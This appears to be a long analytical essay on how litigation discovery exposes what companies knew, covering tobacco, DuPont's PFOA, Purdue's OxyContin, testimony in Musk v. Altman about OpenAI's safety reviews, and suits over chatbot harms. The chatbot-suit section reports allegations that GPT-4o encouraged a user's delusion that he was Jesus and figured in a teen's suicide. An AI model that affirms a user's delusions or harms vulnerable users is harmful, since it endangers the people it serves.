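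Even an archive this large has gaps of unknown size. In 2004 a court found that eleven senior Philip Morris executives had broken an order to preserve evidence. The court barred them from testifying and fined the company $250,000 for each of them, according to the US Department of Justice. A Reynolds memo discussed "invalidating" unwelcome research reports and removing them from the files. When the memo came up at the Minnesota trial, the Minnesota Daily noted that nothing presented that day suggested anyone had removed a report.

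### PFOA

DuPont used PFOA, which it called C8, to make Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. In April 1981 the company told employees in a prepared answer that it knew of "no evidence of birth defects" from C8 among its own staff. In a 1991 draft press release it wrote that the chemical had no known ill effects in people at the levels detected. *The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) reports both statements and compares DuPont's and 3M's internal documents with the published science.

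The papers cast doubt on those statements. A 1970 DuPont memo called C8 (PFOA) "highly toxic when inhaled." By 1981 the company had recorded eight pregnancies among exposed workers, and two of the babies had eye defects. It moved women out of the exposed jobs and presented this as a precaution. In 1984 it learned that PFOA was in the local water supply. In 1991 its scientists set an internal safety limit of one part per billion for drinking water, and that same year the company found three times that level in one local district. *The Lawyer Who Became DuPont's Worst Nightmare* (Rich, 2016) reported that the company did not tell the public.

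Two affected babies out of eight is alarming, but the numbers are too small to establish a cause. The water result is much better evidence against the company because it requires no inference about disease, and DuPont both set the limit and measured the water itself.

These records came out through a lawsuit over dying cattle. Robert Bilott, who normally defended chemical companies, sued DuPont in the summer of 1999 for Wilbur Tennant, a farmer whose herd grazed next to a DuPont landfill. In a study of the deaths, veterinarians chosen by DuPont and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) blamed how Tennant cared for his herd. Bilott asked for everything DuPont had on PFOA. The company refused, and in the fall of 2000 a judge ordered it to comply. DuPont sent more than 110,000 pages in no order, some of them half a century old.

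In March 2001 Bilott sent regulators a 972-page letter with 136 exhibits. DuPont asked a federal court to stop him from giving the government what he had found, and the court refused. If the court had agreed, DuPont's files might have stayed private, as the Meltons' evidence did.

EPA accused DuPont of breaking its legal duty to report what it knew. DuPont settled in 2005 for a $10.25 million penalty and $6.25 million of environmental projects, according to EPA's *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company and The Chemours Company PFOA Settlements*. It admitted no liability. The penalty was the largest of its kind EPA had obtained, but Gaber and colleagues put the total settlement at under 2% of what DuPont earned in a year from PFOA sales. DuPont told Rich that it had volunteered health information to EPA over the years. When he asked for evidence, it sent two letters, both addressed to West Virginia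 agencies.

It was harder to prove that the water had harmed residents who drank it. DuPont's studies covered animals and factory workers, so the company could argue that the neighbors' much lower exposure was harmless, and nobody had data to refute it. Under a 2004 class settlement, DuPont agreed to pay for an independent panel of scientists to study whether the exposure was harmful. Nearly 70,000 people were paid about $400 each to give blood and have medical examinations. The research took seven years and cost DuPont $33 million.

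From December 2011 the panel reported "probable links" between PFOA and kidney cancer, testicular cancer, thyroid disease, high cholesterol, ulcerative colitis and pre-eclampsia. *Pregnancy-Induced Hypertension "Probably Linked" to PFOA Contamination* (Holtcamp, 2012) explained that a probable link meant PFOA had more likely than not increased the disease among these residents. Birth defects, which had worried DuPont in 1981, were not on the list. The company later paid $670.7 million to settle more than 3,500 injury claims. The science is still in dispute, and *The evolution of PFAS epidemiology* (2025) argues that newer studies undermine the findings on kidney cancer and thyroid disease.

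### Opioids

Purdue Pharma began selling OxyContin, a slow-release form of the opioid oxycodone, in 1996. In 2007 an affiliate pleaded guilty to misbranding the drug and admitted that some employees had promoted it as less addictive and less likely to be abused than other painkillers.

The clearest dated record is about OxyContin's strength. *Sackler Embraced Plan to Conceal OxyContin's Strength From Doctors, Sealed Testimony Shows* (Armstrong, ProPublica, 2019) describes emails from May 1997 in which Purdue's head of marketing noted that many doctors thought oxycodone was weaker than morphine, when it is actually stronger. He did not plan to correct them, and Richard Sackler, a senior executive from the family that owned Purdue, agreed. Purdue replied that the drug's label had always made its potency clear. Even if it had, that does not explain why the executives preferred not to correct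 the mistake.

Kentucky sued Purdue in 2007, and its lawyers questioned Sackler under oath in 2015. The case settled that December with the transcript under seal, and the state agreed to destroy its copies of Purdue's documents. The news site STAT went to court to unseal the transcript and won, but Purdue was still appealing when ProPublica obtained a copy and published it in February 2019.

Thousands of other suits targeted the wholesalers that shipped the pills and the pharmacies that sold them. The Drug Enforcement Administration had been collecting data on those shipments all along, and two news organizations fought for the database in the federal litigation in Ohio. In 2019 the public learned from it that companies had distributed 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills between 2006 and 2012.

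Internal emails can show contempt for customers without proving that a company broke the law. Staff at the drug wholesaler AmerisourceBergen emailed each other a parody song about "pillbillies." The song caused outrage at a 2021 trial in West Virginia, but the judge ruled for AmerisourceBergen and the other wholesalers. An appeals court revived the case in 2025.

Opioid settlements now routinely make company documents public. UCSF and Johns Hopkins University started a joint opioid archive in 2021, and Tasker counted more than 6 million documents in it, with about 4 million due from the drugmaker Endo. Purdue's settlement took effect on 1 May 2026, with at least $6.5 billion coming from the Sacklers (Mulvihill, 2026, *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma's settlement, by the numbers*). It replaces the company with a new one and requires a public repository of about 100 million pages, which a 14-member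 board will oversee (Cole Schotz, *Members Of Purdue Public Record Disclosure Board Named*). That would be nearly three times as many pages as Minnesota got from the whole tobacco industry.

### How long disclosure took

| What the company knew | When it knew | When the revealing lawsuit began | When the public learned | Time to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reynolds: its scientist's report on smoking and lung cancer | September 1955 | August 1994 | April 1998 | 42 years 7 months |
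| DuPont: PFOA in local drinking water | 1984 | Summer 1999 | October 2000 | About 16 years |
| DuPont: water at three times its own limit | 1991 | Summer 1999 | March 2001 at the earliest | About 10 years |
| Purdue: decision not to correct doctors about OxyContin's strength | May 1997 | October 2007 | February 2019 | 21 years 9 months |

In October 2000, a water district told its customers that it had detected PFOA and that, according to DuPont, the levels were safe.

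These figures depend heavily on which fact the public was waiting to learn. The surgeon general announced in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men, about eleven years after Teague's survey, but it took four decades for the public to learn that the industry's own scientists had reached that conclusion. Gaber and colleagues write that the industry knew PFOA was toxic by 1970, forty years before the public health community did. Their timeline includes published animal studies from the 1980s that found liver damage, so forty years seems too long for toxicity in general, though it is about right for proof of harm in humans.

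Bilott got the facts out less than two years after filing suit, and Minnesota did so in less than four. Smokers had also sued in the 1950s, but without getting the facts out. The successful plaintiffs could pay for years of work. Minnesota had a large law firm whose senior lawyers read the documents page by page. Bilott's firm supported him for three years without income from the class action before collecting its share of $21.7 million in fees.

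The cases differ in what the documents showed and how they became public. In the tobacco and PFOA cases, company scientists' conclusions contradicted what their companies said publicly, while the Purdue emails were about marketing. The tobacco and opioid settlements required documents to be published, but the PFOA settlements did not. The PFOA documents became public because a judge let Bilott send them to the government and he later donated some to the UCSF archive. Gaber and colleagues want disclosure required in every future settlement with a manufacturer of PFAS, the family of chemicals that includes PFOA.

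### Litigation as a source of regulatory information

Several legal scholars consider this kind of exposure one of the main benefits of litigation. Wagner (2007) argues in *When All Else Fails* that manufacturers know much more about their products' risks than regulators do, and that plaintiffs' lawyers, who can compel documents and profit from finding them, are sometimes better able than an agency to obtain that knowledge. PFOA is a good example because, according to Rich, EPA could test a chemical only after someone provided evidence of harm, and Bilott provided it. Zambrano (2020), in *Discovery as Regulation*, compares discovery to an agency's power to issue subpoenas. On that view, a judge who narrows discovery also weakens enforcement. Shapira (2020), in *Law and Reputation*, emphasizes the role of journalists, who use court files to report misconduct that they could not have documented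 themselves.

Critics reply that litigation is a very expensive way to uncover information. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, estimated that each dollar reaching an injured person costs about another dollar in legal and administrative expenses. They argued that for widely sold products, regulation and the fear of losing customers already provide much of the incentive for safety. They are probably right about many products. But customers and regulators can only react to dangers they know about, and they didn't know about the danger around Parkersburg.

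A more worrying objection is that companies may respond by learning less. Wagner herself argued in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) that if victims need studies to prove what harmed them, a manufacturer is safer from lawsuits without any. The tobacco papers support her argument. In 1980 William Dunn, a Philip Morris scientist, wrote that the lawyers' old position had been to do no biological research, so that the company could plead ignorance. The lawyers had since relaxed that position, but they still wanted his work on nicotine kept hidden.

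It is easy to read too much into such papers, however. Philip Morris shut its nicotine program in the spring of 1984, and outside lawyers sent a critical analysis in July. Another document released in Minnesota nevertheless suggests that the analysis led to the shutdown.

To counter deliberate ignorance, Lahav (2020) proposed in *The Knowledge Remedy* that courts should sometimes make defendants pay for the research they failed to do. The PFOA panel is close to this proposal. Bilott's documents revealed what DuPont knew, but the panel was needed to discover how the water had affected the people drinking it.

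### The cases nobody hears about

These three cases, like later scandals such as Boeing's 737 MAX and the crypto exchange FTX, are famous because their records were damning. When lawyers search a company's files for years and find little, the case usually settles or is forgotten, and no library builds an archive. So the famous cases show that companies sometimes hide serious dangers for decades, but not how often. The Reuters survey of 115 large product-liability litigations can be used to calculate a rate, but Reuters counted sealed evidence relevant to health and safety, which need not have contradicted anything the company said.

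A clean public record is weak evidence that a company behaved well. Japan Tobacco had faced only 24 lawsuits by May 2008, compared with more than 3,000 for British American Tobacco, and was not part of the 1998 national settlement, according to *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in china*. Outsiders therefore know far less about its internal research and cannot tell whether it behaved better than its rivals.

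Lawyers' choices also shaped what the archives contain. Minnesota's lawyers copied only 1% to 2% of the pages they received, looking for trial exhibits, and other states used those copies. Gaber and colleagues studied 39 documents, all from Bilott's collection. Bilott was looking for evidence against DuPont, so any reassuring studies among the 110,000 pages would have been less likely to reach the researchers.

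A company can have damaging internal documents even when the main claim against its product is wrong. In the 1990s, embarrassing internal memos helped drive a wave of lawsuits claiming that silicone breast implants caused diseases throughout the body. The manufacturer Dow Corning had already gone bankrupt when the Institute of Medicine published its review of the research, *Safety of Silicone Breast Implants* (1999). The review found no good evidence that implants caused these diseases, although ruptures and other local complications were common.

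### How far the comparison with AI holds

An AI developer's files would probably look quite different from Reynolds's. The makers of cigarettes and Teflon sold them for years while denying harm that was already happening. AI developers publish many of the risks themselves, in system cards and lately in incident reports, and some of their leaders talk openly about catastrophe. OpenAI, for example, has said publicly that it thinks its models are getting dangerously good at hacking.

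Much of the danger from AI is also uncertain. A message in which an engineer predicted disaster would prove that she was worried, and perhaps that her managers knew it, but not that she was right. Other engineers at the same company may well have disagreed with her.

DuPont's water test is a closer parallel. The company set a limit, measured a value above it and did not tell the people affected. AI safety frameworks consist largely of similar limits, and developers run the tests themselves. Unlike DuPont, they publish their limits, but they often publish only part of the results, as with Anthropic's estimate of its research speed-up.

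When DuPont learned that Bilott was preparing a suit for the residents, it announced that it would re-evaluate its limit of one part per billion. A team of company and state scientists raised it to 150. EPA later replaced that figure with 0.5, and by 2017 with 0.07, about two thousand times lower than the team's limit. AI developers also loosen their limits, as Zhu's count of revised commitments found, and they may have better reasons, since the early thresholds were partly guesswork. A published revision seldom shows whether the developer learned something new or was about to exceed the old limit, but dated drafts and test results might.

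Delays in disclosure are a bigger problem for AI than they were for tobacco. A smoker in 1998 could still use what Rodgman wrote in 1955, because cigarettes had not changed much. AI developers replace their models within months, so even a case as quick as Bilott's would mostly produce facts about a model that few people still use. Evidence of how a company makes release decisions should stay useful longer, provided the same people are still making them.

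It is also less clear who would pay for the work. Tennant and Minnesota sued over harm they had already suffered, dead cattle in his case and hospital bills in the state's, but a catastrophe that has not happened has no victims who could sue. For now, some of the plaintiffs best able to fund years of discovery against an AI developer are its competitors and estranged founders, who will look for evidence that helps their own case.

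## Testimony about OpenAI's safety reviews in Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk helped start OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and put $38 million into it in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He now competes with it through his company xAI. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its partner Microsoft, claiming that they had turned a charity into a business to enrich themselves. He lost in May 2026, and the court made no finding on safety. But the suit required several people who had helped run OpenAI to testify about whether the company followed its own rules for reviewing new models.

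### How the evidence came out

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, then again in federal court in Oakland that August. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed some of his claims, including false advertising, in May 2025. GDN Online reported that two claims remained by closing arguments: breach of charitable trust (roughly, using a charity's assets for something other than its purpose) and unjust enrichment. Musk wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages, the reversal of OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, and the removal of Altman and Brockman, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

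Musk could have won on both claims without proving that any model was unsafe. Safety reviews came up mainly because of Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023. The board said at the time that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and a magistrate judge ruled that the firing was relevant to Musk's case. Lawyers could therefore ask why the directors had distrusted Altman, and part of the answer was a conversation about a safety review.

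The main witnesses gave depositions in 2025. In early January 2026 thousands of pages of evidence became public, including parts of the depositions of Altman, Brockman and three of the directors who had voted to fire Altman (Heath, *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). On 15 January Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the case and sent it to a jury. One of the defendants' representatives called the suit "baseless" and part of a pattern of harassment (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, 2026). Jury selection began on 27 April, and The Verge (2026) kept a running list of the exhibits that became public from 29 April.

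Musk's lawyers lacked at least one relevant document when they questioned Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, on 1 October 2025. Besides his memo about Altman, Sutskever had written a similar one criticizing Brockman. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo complained that his side had never received it. Sutskever's lawyer answered that Molo's team had known about the Brockman memo and never asked for it. They did not resolve the dispute that day, and Molo said he would take it to the court.

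Press reports of the trial need some care because they can conflict. According to Bloomberg Government's account of Altman's testimony, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, recalled that Musk was "creating chaos" among the executives. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* reports that she said this about Altman, which fits the rest of her testimony much better. At least part of the transcript of Sutskever's testimony is public, so anyone can read the questions as well as the answers.

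### GPT-4 Turbo and the Deployment Safety Board

Before Altman's firing, Sutskever, who was also a director, sent a 52-page memo about him to three independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. On the first page, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying." He headed one section "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB." The heading refers to Mira Murati; Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel; and the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), an internal OpenAI body that reviews risky model releases.

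Questioned by Molo in the deposition, Sutskever confirmed that this was his view at the time and that he thought the directors should fire Altman. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, then asked how he knew about the DSB. He said he got the story and the screenshots in that section from Murati. He had not talked to Kwon, and he did not know whether the model in question, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the DSB or whether Altman had wanted it to. "But back then, I thought I knew it," he said. He gave similar answers about the memo's claims about Altman's and Brockman's earlier careers, which he had also taken from Murati without checking them with the men concerned.

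When Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, Sutskever said no, but he said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this." He also called secondhand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation." His memo had suggested people for the directors to talk to, but he didn't know whether they had done so. After the cross-examination, the memo is still good evidence of what Sutskever believed and what he told the directors, but poor evidence of what Altman said about the DSB.

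Sutskever's interests are hard to weigh. He now runs a competitor, Safe Superintelligence, but he still had a stake in OpenAI that had gained value since he left. Heath reported that Sutskever owned $4 billion of vested OpenAI shares when the board fired Altman. Sutskever also thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. He therefore had financial reasons not to damage the company, which makes his accusations somewhat more credible and his concessions somewhat less so.

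*Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) describes a video of Murati's deposition that the jury watched on 6 May. In it, Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB. A lawyer asked whether that was true, and she said, "No." She had checked with Kwon, whose account did not match Altman's, and as a precaution she made sure the model went through the DSB anyway. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

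If Murati is right, OpenAI did review GPT-4 Turbo, but its chief executive gave her a false account of what the lawyers had decided. That is still worrying for anyone who relies on OpenAI's internal reviews, because she says the model went through the DSB only after she doubted him and asked a second person. A more junior or more trusting employee might have taken his word for it.

She may also have been wrong about why the two accounts differed. Kwon could have said something ambiguous, or Altman could have misunderstood him. Murati called the difference a "misalignment," which would fit a misunderstanding as well as a lie. Kwon could help settle this, but he isn't among the witnesses Big Technology listed for the first two weeks of the trial. Peters reports that Kwon's version differed from Altman's but doesn't say what it was. Privilege might be one reason for the omission, if Kwon was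 giving legal advice. Eddy had asked Sutskever whether he was sure that Kwon was general counsel at the time, and Sutskever could not remember Kwon's title.

A dated entry in the DSB's files would show whether the review took place and whether it came before the launch, which isn't clear from Peters's account. Murati's testimony was about what Altman told a colleague, so determining whether a release without review would have broken a promise to the public would also require whatever OpenAI had published about the DSB by the launch.

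Murati did not present the episode mainly as a safety problem, either. She said her criticism of Altman was "completely management related" and that she wanted him to lead clearly and stop undermining her. Her complaints had helped bring about the board's decision to fire him, but she testified that the decision had put OpenAI at "catastrophic risk of falling apart." Field (2026) wrote in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that the records Murati had kept "mostly confuse her own story." Toner said in her deposition that Murati had not wanted to explain to her team how much her conversations with the board had contributed to the firing. This weakens Murati's testimony about the firing more than her testimony about the DSB. She could have thought both that Altman was dishonest and that removing him overnight would wreck the company. She too now runs a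 competitor, Thinking Machines Lab, so she has a commercial reason to want OpenAI to look bad.

By the end of that week the jury had heard the DSB story several times, which may have made it sound better confirmed than it was. Sutskever got the story from Murati. McCauley gave much the same account in her testimony, but she had received Sutskever's memo, and press reports of her testimony don't mention another source.

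David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour as an expert on nonprofits, had no knowledge of the events. According to Piedmont Exedra, his answers assumed facts that Molo said he would prove, including that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. That seems right as a general statement about boards. But the assumption that Altman released the model without a review contradicts Murati, the only one of these witnesses who had spoken to both Altman and Kwon, unless the review she arranged came after the launch.

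Microsoft's lawyer, Randall Jackson, attacked Schizer for knowing nothing about AI technology. Schizer replied that he didn't need that knowledge to judge what a nonprofit's board should do. Schizer was probably right, and the facts that Molo had given him were more open to challenge.

### GPT-4 in India

The evidence is weaker for another episode, in which Microsoft is said to have released a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the DSB had reviewed it. If this happened, it was more serious than the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, because the public would have been using a model the DSB had not reviewed.

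Much of what the trial revealed about OpenAI's safety reviews came from one question to Schizer, an expert witness. According to Sarkari Forms' *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a repost of a Business Insider article, Molo asked him about complaints that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 without first going through OpenAI's safety review. Schizer answered that if a chief executive withholds such information from the board, "it's a big problem." Molo's question is not evidence that the test took place, and Schizer's answer was about whether Altman told the directors, not who allowed the test.

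According to the same article, McCauley testified that Altman had wrongly claimed the legal department told him GPT-4 Turbo needed no review before its launch in India. This seems to combine the two episodes. Murati described a dispute over GPT-4 Turbo and, in Peters's account, did not mention India, while the question to Schizer was about a version of the older GPT-4. McCauley may have mixed them up, or a reporter may have compressed two answers into one sentence. On its own, that sentence implies that OpenAI launched GPT-4 Turbo in India without a review, which Murati's testimony does not support.

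Records should exist that could settle whether any test in India came before DSB approval. Microsoft was a defendant, so Musk's lawyers could ask it for documents. Its release logs would include the dates of any test, the version of the model and the number of users who received it, and the DSB's files would include the date of approval.

### The safety teams

Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified on 7 May. She had been on the AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. The Superalignment team worked on keeping such systems under human control. By the end of 2024 OpenAI had decided to dissolve both teams. Their members could look for other jobs in the company, but Campbell saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, and about half of her team left. She told the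 jury that OpenAI would find it difficult to achieve its mission without that kind of work.

Campbell knew about the team closures first-hand, and the cross-examination, as Piedmont Exedra reported it, did not dispute them. Their effect on safety is less clear, because a company that closes a team can either move its work elsewhere or drop it. OpenAI's later dispute with the press over whether it had disbanded its preparedness team raises the same question. Campbell could say what happened to her colleagues, but staffing lists and computing budgets from before and after 2024 would be much better evidence of how much research survived. Her testimony also wasn't about whether OpenAI had skipped a review for any particular model.

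OpenAI's lawyers asked Campbell whether developing AI required enormous computing power of the kind Microsoft supplied. She agreed that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission." Other answers were more awkward for Musk. She said that xAI probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. She also said she had signed the 2023 staff letter calling for Altman's return because she feared that OpenAI's employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

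The comparison with xAI was useful to OpenAI's lawyers because Musk was presenting himself as the defender of safety. It doesn't help much with judging OpenAI's conduct, since a company can be more careful than xAI and still break its own rules.

### What the directors heard

Toner and McCauley had first-hand knowledge of what Altman had told the board. Toner testified that the directors often learned about important events at OpenAI from Twitter instead of from him. McCauley, who had joined in 2018, blamed his behavior for "repeated crisis events" and said the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could believe him.

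She also said that the board's control over the company depended on its leaders keeping it informed. OpenAI's present safety framework has a similar weakness, since the board committee that oversees release decisions can't do its job unless it hears about releases that went wrong.

Eddy used Sutskever's deposition to question the directors' judgment. Sutskever agreed that they had rushed Altman's removal, which he blamed on their inexperience in board matters. He thought Toner and McCauley had some familiarity with OpenAI's operations but found it hard to say how much. Eddy also brought up a proposal, made in the days after the firing, to merge OpenAI with Anthropic. Sutskever said he had been very unhappy about it and that the other directors had been much more supportive.

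All this may persuade people that the board handled the firing badly, but even inexperienced directors can know whether they learned of a launch from Twitter. The best check on their account would be the emails and briefing papers Altman sent them. If he had told them in advance about the events Toner had in mind, OpenAI would presumably have wanted to produce the message.

### OpenAI's account

Altman took the stand on 12 May to answer the accusation that he "stole a charity" (Ruwitch, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*). He argued that OpenAI needed a for-profit structure to raise enough money to build safe and powerful AI. He said Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI too, and to control it and even pass that control to his children. When Molo confronted him with what Murati, Sutskever and Toner had said, Altman replied, "I believe I am an honest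 and trustworthy businessperson," according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*.

His lawyers then filed a brief accusing Molo of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations," Tech Brew reported. They had a point about the parts of Sutskever's memo that he had never checked, and about the facts that Molo asked Schizer to assume. The accusation is much weaker against Murati's testimony, because she testified under oath about her own conversations. Altman's general defense of his honesty doesn't answer her testimony. He could answer it with his own recollection of what Kwon had told him, preferably backed up by a message.

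Eddy's questions to Sutskever suggest how OpenAI might have answered more fully. She asked whether GPT-4 Turbo had "actually" gone through the DSB, and whether Altman had supported or opposed that. The story would look much less damaging if it had and he had supported it. But lawyers' questions are not evidence, and Sutskever could not answer these.

Eddy also asked about the investigation that the law firm WilmerHale conducted for a committee of the new board after the firing. Sutskever had spoken to the investigators. He said he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, whom she named in connection with the committee, but that he was too far removed from the investigation to judge it. The interview notes might well cover the DSB and would date from when memories were fresh, but a company can often claim privilege over such notes.

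OpenAI also defended itself by attacking Musk. Its lead lawyer, William Savitt, asked him whether running an AI company for profit was a safety risk. Musk said it created "some safety risk" and agreed that xAI had the same problem, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. Savitt then asked what he knew about OpenAI's safety procedures and mentioned its "safety card," an informal name for a system card. "Why would it be a card?" Musk replied, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*. This was an unimpressive answer from someone suing partly in the name of safety, but his ignorance doesn't weaken the evidence about the DSB. Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018, and none of that evidence came from him.

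### The verdict and the appeal

Judge Gonzalez Rogers kept the largest safety questions out of the trial. "Issues of extinction are excluded," Lopatto (2026) recorded in a live blog from the courtroom. When Molo asked what his AI expert, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, could discuss, the judge told him that existential risk was outside the scope of the trial. The exclusion was reasonable in a case about charity law, since jurors did not need a view on human extinction to decide whether OpenAI had misused a donation. But it also meant that nobody would question OpenAI's executives at length about how the company assessed its most serious risks.

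After two weeks of testimony, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) observed that neither side had produced a decisive document. Judge Gonzalez Rogers said the trial "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe." The nine jurors didn't have to say whom they believed about safety, because on 18 May they decided, after two hours, that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, and the judge accepted its verdict the same day. Fortune (2026) reported her saying she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot."

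The jury found that Musk had known about the conduct he complained of by 2021, and he did not sue until 2024, after the three-year limit had passed, according to Capital Brief. The verdict form, which The Decoder (2026) reproduced, shows that jurors answered only the questions about timing. The disputes over GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, the firing and the end of Campbell's team all came after 2021. Jurors could therefore have reached the same verdict whether or not they believed Murati. OpenAI won the case, but the verdict is not a finding that its safety reviews were sound.

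Musk made the opposite mistake when he wrote that there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by stealing a charity. He called the verdict a "calendar technicality", and he was right that the jury never reached the merits, but that means his accusation remains unproved. Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reported that he planned to appeal to the Ninth Circuit. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because when Musk knew enough to sue is a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn a jury's factual findings. If he won, the likely result would be more proceedings about the charity, and a ruling on whether Altman misled Murati about the DSB would still be unlikely.

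Tech Brew reported that allegations from the trial prompted an inquiry by the House Oversight Committee and that Republican attorneys general called for a federal review of Altman's investments. Toner had already said publicly, on a podcast in 2024, that executives had given the board evidence of Altman "lying and being manipulative." The lawsuit added to the public record the DSB section of the memo, Murati's account under oath and Sutskever's admission that he had not checked it.

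Those details came out roughly two years after the 2023 memo. OpenAI had replaced GPT-4 Turbo by then, but Altman is still chief executive. Kwon, whose account of the conversation could do the most to settle the matter, is now chief strategy officer.

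## Lawsuits over harm from chatbots and driver-assistance software

People who sue over a chatbot or a car's driving software usually have to prove that it hurt someone, whereas Elon Musk could have won his suit against OpenAI without such proof. Lawyers in these harm cases therefore look for conversation logs, staff warnings about the product, and data on what it did just before someone was injured. The public has seen much more of these records in some cases than in others.

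| Case | What the public has | Stage in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raine and related suits v. OpenAI | Complaints, users' conversations, some emails from OpenAI | Coordinated in San Francisco, no trial yet |
| Character.AI cases | Complaints and users' conversations | Settled in January 2026 |
| New Mexico v. Meta | Quoted internal messages about chatbots; trial evidence and findings, mostly about social media | Meta owes $375 million and $567 million, and has said it will appeal |
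| Benavides v. Tesla | Crash data, testimony and a verdict | $243 million verdict, on appeal |

### The suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a teenager from Orange County, California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August over his conversations with GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated their case with twelve others, partly so they could share discovery, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that 33 suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman by December.

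OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, which would protect it from product liability law. Under that law, a company can have to pay for a defective design even if it was careful, so the case would center on the design and the alternatives the company rejected. If Schulman agrees with OpenAI, the families could still sue for negligence and ask for many of the same documents, but they would have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

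The allegation most directly relevant to OpenAI's safety claims is that the company compressed months of safety testing for GPT-4o into one week. The Raines' lawyers made it in 2025, and Tech Justice Law repeated it in *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, filed for a man with bipolar disorder who survived a suicide attempt in March 2025 after GPT-4o had encouraged his belief that he was Jesus. His lawyers also allege that Sam Altman "personally overruled his safety team" to release the model ahead of competitors.

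They support this with damning quotations, most of which were already public and did not come from discovery. The complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" comes from an X post by Jan Leike, who had just resigned as a leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team, and Altman's reply was also a post. The remark that OpenAI "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe" comes from an anonymous source in a Washington Post article of July 2024. Ilya Sutskever's and Mira Murati's accusations against Altman appear in Musk v. Altman, but they concern his conduct up to his firing in November 2023, six months before GPT-4o came out. Tech Justice Law also wrote that the board fired Altman "over safety concerns". That goes further than the trial evidence, since Murati testified that her own criticism was about management.

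The claim about the week rests on a press report, which is fairly good evidence because the Post spoke to people who knew about the launch. OpenAI told the Post that it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch was stressful for its teams. Both accounts could be true if the testers finished everything on their list in a very stressful week. Dated result files and the original schedule would show whether OpenAI cut the testing short.

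Even if the allegation is true, it may not help Lines much. The Post was writing about tests for catastrophic dangers, such as whether a model can help someone build a weapon, and those would not reveal how it treats a man in a manic episode. Lines's own lawyers also describe updates to GPT-4o in November 2024 and January 2025, so the testers in May 2024 never saw the version he was using in March 2025. OpenAI could reasonably object that the launch tests are irrelevant to his injury. If the judge agreed, the litigation could produce thousands of pages on how OpenAI shaped the chatbot's tone without revealing anything about the week of testing that has attracted so much attention.

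OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), its public reply to the Raines, said their complaint had quoted "selective portions" of Adam's chats "that require more context". In its formal answer, the company said ChatGPT had told Adam more than 100 times to seek help. It filed the transcripts under seal, citing their sensitivity, but the family then chose to keep only part of them sealed. Publishing the transcripts seems the best remedy for selective quotation, since anyone could count those messages and read what ChatGPT wrote between them, although the transcripts would not show what OpenAI's staff knew.

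### The undisclosed flag in Doe v. OpenAI

A woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that her ex-boyfriend used ChatGPT to stalk and harass her. Her complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), reproduces emails in which OpenAI told him on 28 August 2025 that it was closing his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. OpenAI rejected his appeal the same day. The next day it reopened the account, apologized, and said it had "incorrectly deactivated" his access. In January 2026 he was under arrest on felony charges that included communicating bomb threats.

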